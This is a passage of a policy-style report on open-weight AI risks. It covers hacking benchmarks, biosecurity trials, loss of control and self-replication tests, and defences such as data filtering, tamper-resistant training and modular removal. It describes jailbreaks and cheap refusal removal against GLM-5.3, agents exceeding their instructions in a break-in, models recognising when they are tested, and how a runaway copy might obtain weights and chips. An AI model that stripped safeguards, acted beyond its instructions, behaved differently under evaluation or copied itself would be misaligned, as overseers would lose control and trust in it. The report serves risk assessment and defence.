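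Memory is less of a problem in Irregular's own attack scenarios, which require a model to carry an attack through many stages that depend on one another. Results on these scenarios improved steadily across the three open models. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages but solved no scenario. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Kimi K3 produced the first verified solution by an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once and refused none.

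Closed models are still far ahead on this measure. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12, though the scenarios were not identical. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 failed to complete any of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve open-ended research on real software. Irregular attributes the remaining gap mostly to the open models being less reliable over long attacks, since they already know the techniques. This suggests that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview at building exploits but may not match the best closed models at complete operations. A skilled criminal could make up for some of that shortfall by taking over whenever the model got stuck.

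### Who gains from which result

Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits if customers and legislators see a rival's open model as dangerous. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills, three days after Z.ai's announcement. Z.ai has the opposite interest in regulation, but it too wants a high score, because a model that finds flaws well sells better. Its agreement with Anthropic about GLM-5.3's ability is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

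CAISI, which reported an American lead, is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI. Irregular sells security services, so it benefits when people worry about AI attacks. ExploitBench was given free use of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, though it says its analysis was independent.

The testers all have interests, though not all the same ones, and they agree that GLM-5.3 is better than its open predecessors and worse than the newest closed models. Outsiders can repeat the GLM-5.3 half of Anthropic's comparison because the weights and ExploitBench are both public. To repeat the other half, they would need Anthropic's permission to use Mythos Preview with its filters off. A government that wants to rely on such comparisons could make giving outsiders this kind of access a condition of publishing them.

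### Attacks outside the laboratory

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The clearest public report of attackers using an open model is still CrowdStrike's report on DeepSeek. It is evidence that criminals or spies find open models useful, but it doesn't show how much the model helped, since the same hackers might have succeeded with other tools.

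Lambert's observation is evidence against the most alarming predictions, which were that attacks would multiply within days. It is weak evidence about slower effects, because the weights had been public for less than six weeks when he wrote, and intruders often stay in a network for longer than that before anyone notices.

Investigators would also struggle to recognise such an attack. An exploit does the same thing whether a person or a model wrote it, and the victim sees the intrusion but not the computer used to plan it. If the attacker ran the model privately, no company has a record of the requests. With luck, investigators may find the attacker's server with the model or its instructions still on it. Otherwise they have to guess from the speed of the attack or the style of the code, and the attacker may have used several models.

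Attacks that used closed models are easier to trace because the developer has the records. Anthropic has published accounts of criminals using Claude in break-ins and of an espionage campaign that relied on it. Counts of known AI-assisted attacks will therefore overrepresent closed models. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about an open model than about a stronger closed one because people can run open models privately. He expects criminals to manage teams of hacking agents on private machines, with the agents helping at many stages of an attack. His essay is a forecast about GLM-5.2, which did much worse in the tests than GLM-5.3.

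Governments could improve the evidence by requiring organisations that report a break-in to preserve any AI tools or prompts they recover. They could also set up decoy networks and study how intruders behave in them. Until they take steps like these, a lack of attributed attacks could mean either very little misuse or quite a lot.

### Open models in defence

Defenders' use of open models is better documented, partly because defenders have no reason to hide it. In the best-known case, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in after closed models had refused much of the work. The intruders left a trail of roughly 17,600 actions (PentesterLab, 2026), which would take a person more than seven working weeks to read at one action a minute.

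GLM-5.2 was good enough to investigate the break-in, although it had scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. This work mostly requires a model that can read a lot of technical material quickly and won't refuse when the material contains an attack, and it doesn't require the ability to build exploits. So the case doesn't show that defenders need the weights of the strongest hacking models.

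To find and repair flaws before an attack, a defender needs the same skill as the attacker. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders to whom Anthropic gave Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This shows that trusted access to a closed model can work for organisations the developer has chosen. A small company or a volunteer who maintains free software may not be among them. For them, GLM-5.3 may be the first model of this strength they can use without asking permission, and Fasano and colleagues accept that its abilities can also benefit defenders.

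### What it costs to run one

Running a downloaded model requires a computer with enough memory to hold it. Irregular gives GLM-5.2's size as 750 billion weights, and eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* puts the base it shares with GLM-5.3 at 700 billion. (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion for GLM-5.3, which is hard to reconcile with Z.ai's statement that the base hasn't changed.) CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 that uses one byte per weight, on rented Nvidia data-centre chips. One type it used, the H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing 750 billion weights takes six of them, and a standard server with eight has memory left for the calculations.

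Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it would fill 20 such chips, or most of three servers. The table uses a rent of about $100 per chip per day, which is implied by Interconnects' rough estimate for an even larger model.

| Way of running the model | Equipment | Approximate cost | Who can see the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 on a rented server | 8 data-centre chips | $800 a day | The renter, though the cloud company can see who is paying |
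| Kimi K3 on rented servers | 24 data-centre chips | $2,400 a day | The same |
| GLM-5.3 through a paid interface | None | $1.40 per million tokens read, $4.40 per million written | The company that runs the interface |

The interface is much cheaper for occasional use. The joint test allowed Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on the simulated network. An attempt of that length would cost between $140 and $440 at GLM-5.3's prices, depending on how many tokens the model read and wrote. Mythos Preview's run through ExploitBench cost about $36,400, or roughly $300 per attempt.

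A teenager who couldn't afford $800 a day could still pay to use a company's interface and hope the company doesn't look closely. People can also compress a large model to run on less equipment if they accept slower or worse answers. Defenders face the cost too. Hugging Face had the staff and machines to run GLM-5.2 during a break-in, but a hospital or town council under attack would need someone to have set up the model in advance.

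## Testing for biological weapons and loss of control

The risk of biological weapons is the main argument for restricting open weights, although the evidence for it is much thinner than for hacking. Testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine, but they can't ask anyone to make a dangerous pathogen. They use proxies, such as exam questions about laboratory work or harmless tasks that need similar skills, and each proxy covers only part of what an attacker would have to do.

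Biological weapons get this attention because the possible harm is so large. A contagious pathogen can spread from a single release, and defence against it is slow. Nearly all developers' published safety frameworks set triggers for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Some groups also want to cause mass casualties. Specialists quoted in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995, and worried that AI could make an attack easier for a similar group.

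Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank RAND, says that getting information from a model is one small step in the long process of carrying out a biological attack. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), she explains that an attacker would still need materials, laboratory work and a way to release the agent, and could fail at any stage. Her team can test individual stages, but she considers the risk across the whole process really hard to test.

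### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before August 2025, developers of open models usually assessed misuse by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this tests the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker will use a modified one. Their team at OpenAI therefore modified gpt-oss-120b for harm before the company published it. They imagined a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars' worth of computing who could not have built such a model from scratch. The work had three steps:

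1. Remove the refusals. The team trained the model further and rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. It soon refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities.
2. Increase the dangerous ability. They trained one version on biology problems, with a web browser to help it, and another on hacking puzzles. Some of the biology material took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have.
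3. Compare the result with other models. For biology these were OpenAI's closed model o3, with its refusals removed, and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two questions behind the release decision. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

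OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It roughly matched o3 on four more tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss was below High too. On the second question, the modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, scoring about three to five points above DeepSeek's model on SecureBio's tests. But on most tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss, so OpenAI published the weights.

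The hacking version barely improved. Every model scored zero in OpenAI's simulated networks unless it had hints, which Wallace and colleagues attributed more to general weaknesses, such as poor time management, than to a lack of hacking knowledge. That finding doesn't apply to later models, since Kimi K3 carried out a complete attack on a simulated network less than a year afterwards.

### How much the protocol can prove

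If the modified model had reached High, OpenAI would have known that an attacker could also bring it to that level, but its failure to do so shows only that OpenAI's own attempt fell short. Wallace and colleagues admit that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and that other researchers have achieved better performance by giving models elaborate tools. Someone who has the weights can keep trying for years with newer methods. Z.ai's gains with GLM-5.3 show how much a model can improve when its developer continues training from the same base.

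OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other open models for harm, so it underestimated their worst case and probably overstated how much risk gpt-oss added beyond them. The protocol may still have understated the absolute risk from gpt-oss.

The first conclusion also depends on OpenAI's rating of o3, because any error in that rating carries over to gpt-oss. The margin may have been narrow, since OpenAI was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Özcan and colleagues note that OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025 for more testing, but object that it made the decision under its own framework and without outside oversight. SecureBio's involvement only partly answers this objection, since OpenAI still set the threshold and judged the result. Users have since published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with refusals removed, so OpenAI was right to test such a version.

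Even with these limits, the protocol is much better than counting refusals, and a regulator could require it. Someone outside the company would need to choose the threshold and repeat part of the attack. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and they recommend assessing absolute as well as marginal risk.

### Novices in a laboratory

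A model that scores well on written questions may not be able to help someone who has never worked in a laboratory. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about why experiments go wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test. The latest models scored 55 to 61 percent on their own, but novices who used models scored only 28 percent.

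*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, with a harmless virus as the product. They received goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

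| | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Success rate that specialists and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Success rate the team assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Grew cells successfully (one of the core tasks) | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models clearly didn't turn novices into virologists, and the specialists had expected much more of them. But the main result is a difference of one person, and so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect.

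Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. The team chose this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result. People with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

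Whether a factor of 1.4 is alarming depends on how many people try and how many would succeed anyway:

Added attacks per year = attempts × chance of success without a model × (factor − 1)

Suppose 100 people a year tried to carry out a biological attack, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding. If a model multiplied that chance by 1.4, it would add 0.004 attacks a year, or one every 250 years. If each attack killed ten million people, the added deaths would average 40,000 a year. These inputs are invented. Nobody knows the real ones even roughly, and a trial with paid volunteers can't measure whether a model might also persuade more people to try, so people who agree about the trial can still disagree completely about the danger.

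The trial probably made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. But the models may also have been somewhat more useful than the trial showed, because participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

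Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and the models in the trial are now old. Anyone can now download GLM-5.2, which is probably stronger in general than the models the participants used. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, months after the trial ended.

### The open models of 2026

Public tests of these newer open models more often measure how readily the models answer than whether their answers would work. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 includes detailed hacking scores but no comparable score for weapons-related biology. CAISI did ask the model a private set of sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them than American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. The test scored compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a confident wrong answer counted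 as much as a right one, which is a serious gap given Torres's experience with novices.

CAISI does measure accuracy in its general science tests. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent on a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0 percent. The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests hacking, where GPT-5.5 scored almost twice as high as GLM-5.2. Open models may therefore be closer to the frontier in scientific knowledge than in hacking, but solving olympiad problems is very different from laboratory work on pathogens.

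The non-profit SaferAI tested biology more directly. It found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. RAND also tested several open models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of frontier models. Guerra's team could remove the safeguards easily and cheaply, so refusal rates mostly show what a casual user will encounter.

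Other open models have had even less public testing for biology. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only for hacking before Moonshot released its weights. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on hacking, programming, mathematics and scientific knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model from November, gives the developer's own judgement that the model's knowledge of chemistry is comparable to that of other open models and adds no risk. Such a comparison becomes less reassuring as other open models become more capable. Governments may also be keeping some results private, because a precise account of what a model can do in biology could help an attacker, but outsiders can't check whether private results justify a restriction.

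OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened the precautions on their closed models in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that the models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. By September 2026, all three were monitoring accounts and vetting users who wanted advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. If open models are only months behind closed ones, people will soon be able to download models with similar capabilities and use them without vetting or monitoring.

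This argument is the best reason to worry about open models in biology, but its first premise is weak because "We cannot rule it out" expresses caution, not a finding that the models help. The closed models' safeguards don't have a clean record either. SecureBio assessed an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.4 and found strong high-level reasoning, which it thought could help experts plan sophisticated work, but it hadn't systematically tested whether a motivated user could get past the safeguards.

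The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab might fill some of these gaps. The UK set it up with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab could test open models without anyone's permission, and repeating the novice trial with a strong open model would be especially useful.

### Models that design DNA

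Some biological models produce DNA sequences instead of text. In August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, said that their Evo models had helped design complete working genomes. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed bacteria. The viruses don't infect people and may be useful against bacterial disease. But in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the presenter called the result a "powerful warning sign".

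A design model mainly helps someone who already knows what to ask for and how to make and test the result, whereas the worry about chatbots is that they help novices. A general-purpose agent could raise both worries if it learns to run design models for its user. For now, a rule written for chatbots would do little about design models. Hindustan Times notes that a relatively lightweight model trained on good biological data can do this design work. Such a model could fall below every compute threshold in current law, and the American laws cover only general-purpose models. A government worried about design models would need a separate rule based on what a model can design.

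### Agents that no developer can switch off

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. With open weights, the concern is an agent that acts outside its instructions on a machine its developer can't reach. OpenAI was slow to notice that its models had broken into Hugging Face, but could stop them once it did. If someone runs an open model on rented servers, only that person or the cloud company can stop it, and both may fail to notice a problem. Someone could also let an agent loose deliberately.

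This is a prospective risk. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. However, the break-in at Hugging Face shows that agents can exceed their instructions in ways that harm outsiders.

Testers have to measure both whether a model can escape control and whether it tends to try. The second is harder to measure. One test in the European dashboard uses multiple-choice questions about whether a model wants power or survival, but its answers may not predict its actions. Beam's developer instead ran audits that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, and rated the risk "Limited", partly because it could still measure the model's behaviour before release. In a small self-published audit of Kimi K3, Anzen Research found that the rate of misaligned behaviour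 differed several-fold between two test set-ups. The model also recognised almost every time that it was being tested, so good behaviour under those conditions is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Models with open weights are harder to test because users can fine-tune them, which can change a model's tendencies as well as its refusals. A developer can fine-tune its model as an attacker seeking biological knowledge would, as OpenAI did, but it can't test every version that users will make for ordinary purposes, and any of these might behave differently from the original.

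### Copying itself

An agent that could copy itself to new machines would be much harder to stop. RepliBench, a test UK AISI published in April 2025, measures the skills this would take. It has 86 tasks in 20 groups, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights and keeping the copy running. With ten attempts at each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025.

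These figures come from separate, simplified tasks, so they don't mean that a model could copy itself six times out of ten. If an agent had to get through five stages in a row, with a 60 percent chance at each, it would succeed about 8 percent of the time. That rate would be higher if the agent could retry and lower if defenders were alert. Models in the 2025 tests struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. UK AISI thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and hadn't seen a model try to copy itself spontaneously. But these tests predate the 2026 models, which are much better at long tasks.

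An agent that runs on open weights can download them like anyone else, so it avoids one of the hard steps a closed model would face, which is stealing its own weights from a guarded server. Each copy would still need chips to run on. Renting enough for a model the size of GLM-5.2 costs about $800 a day, which the copy would have to earn or steal. This makes large models easier to contain, and chip rental companies are the most practical place to look for runaway copies. Better small models would weaken this limit because they would need fewer chips.

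### Open models in alignment research

Supporters of open release answer that open weights help researchers prevent loss of control. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, often requires looking inside a model or retraining it to see what changes. Outsiders can do this with an open model without asking the developer. Özcan and colleagues, who want stricter conditions for release, still count this as a benefit. Access to the weights is especially useful for studying models that recognise when they are being tested, because researchers can look for signs of that recognition inside the model, suppress them, and check how the model then behaves.

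Apart from the general doubts of Anthropic's chief executive, one reply is that researchers may not need the strongest model. They can do much of this work on older models whose weights are already public, so withholding one new model would hinder them less than claimed. However, some behaviours appear only in more capable systems, and researchers would need a company's permission to study those.

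A developer could reduce this conflict by giving alignment researchers a model's weights before publishing it, while there is still time to act on what they find. This would go further than the early access Z.ai gave its security partners.

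## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

The developer of a closed model can use several safeguards at once, most of which run on its own servers. When a developer publishes the weights, only the safeguards built into the weights go with them. Those safeguards have to withstand someone who can retrain the model in private for as long as they like.

| Safeguard | What happens to it after open release |
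|---|---|
| Monitoring of requests | Stops, except at companies that host the model |
| Identity checks and account bans | The same |
| Filters on requests and answers | Users can leave them out |
| Repairs | The developer can publish a better version, but nobody has to switch |
| Withdrawal | Impossible |
| Trained refusals | Stay in the weights, but users can remove them |
| Missing knowledge | Stays missing until someone teaches it to the model or supplies it in a document |

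A company that hosts an open model can restore some safeguards for its own customers, but an attacker can use another host or run the model on a private machine.

### The cost of removing refusals

People who have a model's weights can remove its trained refusals cheaply and with little loss of ability. Anthropic's researchers did this to GLM-5.3 with about 2,200 chip-hours of computing, worth about $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. The altered copy refused only 2, 3 and 12 percent of harmful requests on three standard tests. It did as well as the original in science and lost only a few percent on some hacking tests. The computing cost less than renting a server that can run the model for a week, so anyone who can afford to use GLM-5.3 privately can probably afford to alter it. Most people don't need to alter a model themselves, because others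 publish altered copies of popular open models.

The original GLM-5.3 wasn't much harder to misuse. ITmedia reports that one simple technique got past its refusals in 64 percent of Anthropic's tests, and another did in 92 percent. Fasano and colleagues point out that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. But a closed model's safeguards usually include filters outside the model, so this doesn't show that Claude's trained refusals would last any longer if Anthropic published the weights.

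Training a model to refuse is a fragile safeguard because it changes what the model does with its knowledge without removing that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote earlier research comparing the effect of fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. They tried to build a deeper safeguard by training a model that never acquired the dangerous knowledge.

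### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The team, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and UK AISI, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from all the data, and the others from versions without text related to biological threats. The full filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant documents. About 92 percent of the main training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
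2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, read the remaining documents and discarded those it rated as too close to the dangerous subject.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the first stage flagged, about 8 percent of the main training set. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

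O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent, against 25 percent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and added a version in which the model can't compare the possible answers. On that version, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading didn't noticeably fall. But the filters deliberately erred toward removing too much, so they also removed a good deal of harmless biology, and a biologist might find gaps that standard tests don't cover.

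The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with defences added after their initial training. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other defences.

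This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost around $140 at the $100 per chip per day assumed earlier for GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They expect an attacker's main difficulty to be finding suitable text, since the WMDP material cost more than $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of that dangerous material an attacker would need. If one person collected it and shared it, others could use it for free.

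Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone supplies while running it. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer. An attacker could therefore give the model a search tool or a folder of scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the papers can also read them, so the model adds less. The model could still help a novice who has the right paper but doesn't understand it. A model trained without data on a subject may also be worse at finding the right papers, as novices are, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

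A second defence, circuit breaking, partly covers this gap. It is applied after the main training and scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, and it stopped the models from using the supplied passages. But no defence worked when the team both fine-tuned a model and supplied the passages. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often raised their scores on the dangerous subject, perhaps because the false documents still familiarised them with biological language.

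Later evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite another experiment in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats, but also OpenAI's finding that a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely disclose how much data they removed, so outsiders can't tell whether filtering itself failed or only OpenAI's filter did. It is also unclear how well filters work across many languages, and whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter ones. The *Deep Ignorance* models were weaker than other open models of their size and had no training as chatbots, so they fall far short of frontier models.

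### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer that has already trained its model can't filter the training data without starting again, so researchers have looked for defences to add afterward. In one approach, the developer simulates an attacker's attempts to retrain the model and adjusts the weights so that retraining achieves less. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced one such method, TAR, and applied it to both knowledge about weapons and refusals. Based on its own tests, the paper described TAR as the first such method to withstand rigorous testing.

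Other researchers then changed the tests. Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025), both cited by O'Brien and colleagues, found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and weaker on unrelated subjects. Casper and colleagues also cite Qi's team for the findings that test results depend heavily on the attacker's settings and that a safeguard that withstands one attack can fail against another. This makes sense because the developer trains the model against particular attacks, and a real attacker can choose a different one.

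Researchers who propose defences often report that they withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that in tests by other people, the best defences added after training last for only several hundred steps of further training. Part of the difference arises because the first figure counts examples and the second counts steps. With 16 examples in each step, as in the *Deep Ignorance* attack, 300 steps use 4,800 examples. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so these defences cause very little delay.

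Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper's team suggests simulating a wider range of attacks, or starting the defensive training while the model is still acquiring its knowledge. They also acknowledge that there may be a fundamental limit to how thoroughly a developer can remove knowledge from a finished model.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

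A developer that filters its training data gets one model with a fixed set of gaps in its knowledge, so it has to train two models if it wants to sell a full version to vetted laboratories and publish a safer one. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both versions from one training run. They developed the method at AE Studio, a technology company, with Anthropic.

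The GRAM method adds a small module to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, it uses both its general weights and the virology modules to predict the next token. Training on the text always updates the virology modules, but it updates the general weights only some of the time (about half in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the modules. During training on general text, the program sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology modules and publish the rest.

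Roland and colleagues measured how well each version predicted text, compared with an ordinary model trained on everything. A score of 1 matches that model fully trained, and 0.5 matches it halfway through training. They began with children's stories and treated four topics as sensitive. With a topic's module in place, GRAM averaged 0.95 on that topic, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. Both scores were well above zero because a model can learn from other stories much of what it needs to predict a story on the removed topic.

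The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the model's general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. With four subjects to keep or remove, one training run gives 16 possible versions.

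GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the data. Filtering let the unlabelled dangerous text into the general weights, and the score on the removed subjects was 0.85. With GRAM it was 0.60, apparently because each subject's module learned most of the unlabelled text on that subject anyway. Developers can't label trillions of tokens perfectly, so tolerance of missing labels may be GRAM's most useful feature. A developer that has good labels and only wants to publish one restricted model could filter instead.

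The evidence on tampering is much weaker. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about 0.5 million tokens of the removed subject, roughly 1/600 of what the *Deep Ignorance* team used. GRAM resisted this retraining about as well as filtering did, but the researchers say the test represents "a limited adversary" and expect a larger attack to restore some of the ability.

They also trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, the versions without virology fell further behind the ordinary model on that subject. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger versions were still better at virology than the smaller ones. This absolute ability matters more to a regulator, because a very large model could lose most of its advantage in virology and still know enough to be dangerous.

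Dario Amodei's July 2026 statement for Anthropic mentions this research as a possible way to make open models safer, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports that the company had not used GRAM in any Claude model and wasn't sure it ever would. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

| | Filtering | Tamper-resistant training | Modular training |
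|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer does it | Before training | After the main training | During training |
| Retraining it has resisted | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Several hundred steps, in other researchers' tests | About 0.5 million tokens, the only amount tried |
| Cost to useful ability | None observed outside biology | Often large when the defence holds | Small in tests of text prediction |
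| Main weakness | The model can use documents that someone supplies | A different attack may defeat it | Nobody has tested it on a frontier model or against a large attack |

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues think much dangerous scientific knowledge is like this. A model can't easily work out the details of a laboratory procedure from novels and news reports.

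Hacking depends much more on general skill. Finding a security flaw requires reading code closely and noticing where it does something the programmer didn't intend, which is much the same as looking for ordinary bugs. A developer could remove descriptions of past attacks from the training data, but removing programming too would take away one of the main reasons people use these models.

A model can also learn to hack without reading about it. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 partly by letting it practise finding flaws after its main training, so filtering the original text would not have removed what it learned that way. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers about it, a very different task from breaking into a browser. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive hacking skills as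 an unsolved problem. Tencent and Moonshot have reportedly reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models before release, and a regulator should find out whether further training restores those abilities.

Dangerous biology is also hard to separate from useful biology, because knowledge that helps someone make a vaccine overlaps with knowledge that helps someone make a weapon. Casper's team concludes from the research so far that filtering lasts better when a developer removes a whole field rather than a narrow topic, so a more durable safeguard will probably make the model less useful to legitimate researchers. Filtering also does little to stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests, because neither takes specialised knowledge.

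### Publishing only part of a model

A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers. People could then study and adapt much of the model, while the developer could still monitor its use and switch it off. But the two parts would have to exchange data for every token, which is slow. Attackers can already reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and Casper and colleagues say researchers don't know how much harder this gets as models grow.

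A developer could also publish the weights in encrypted form, so that the model accepts only requests the developer has encrypted. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 is thousands of times larger. Neither arrangement is strictly open release, since users can't run the whole model independently, but either could serve as a trial period before full publication.

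Some of the 16 unsolved problems on the team's list concern what happens after release. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. Developers can also build identifying marks into the weights, though it is hard to make a mark both inconspicuous and difficult to remove. These methods could help a platform such as Hugging Face find altered copies of a dangerous model among the thousands it hosts, but they can't find copies on private machines.

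### How a regulator could judge a claim of tamper resistance

Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to dismiss tamper resistance, and they want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models. Developers can now call a safeguard durable without saying which attacks it withstood. To make that claim useful, they would need to state how much the attacker could spend, who carried out the attack, and what result would have counted as failure.

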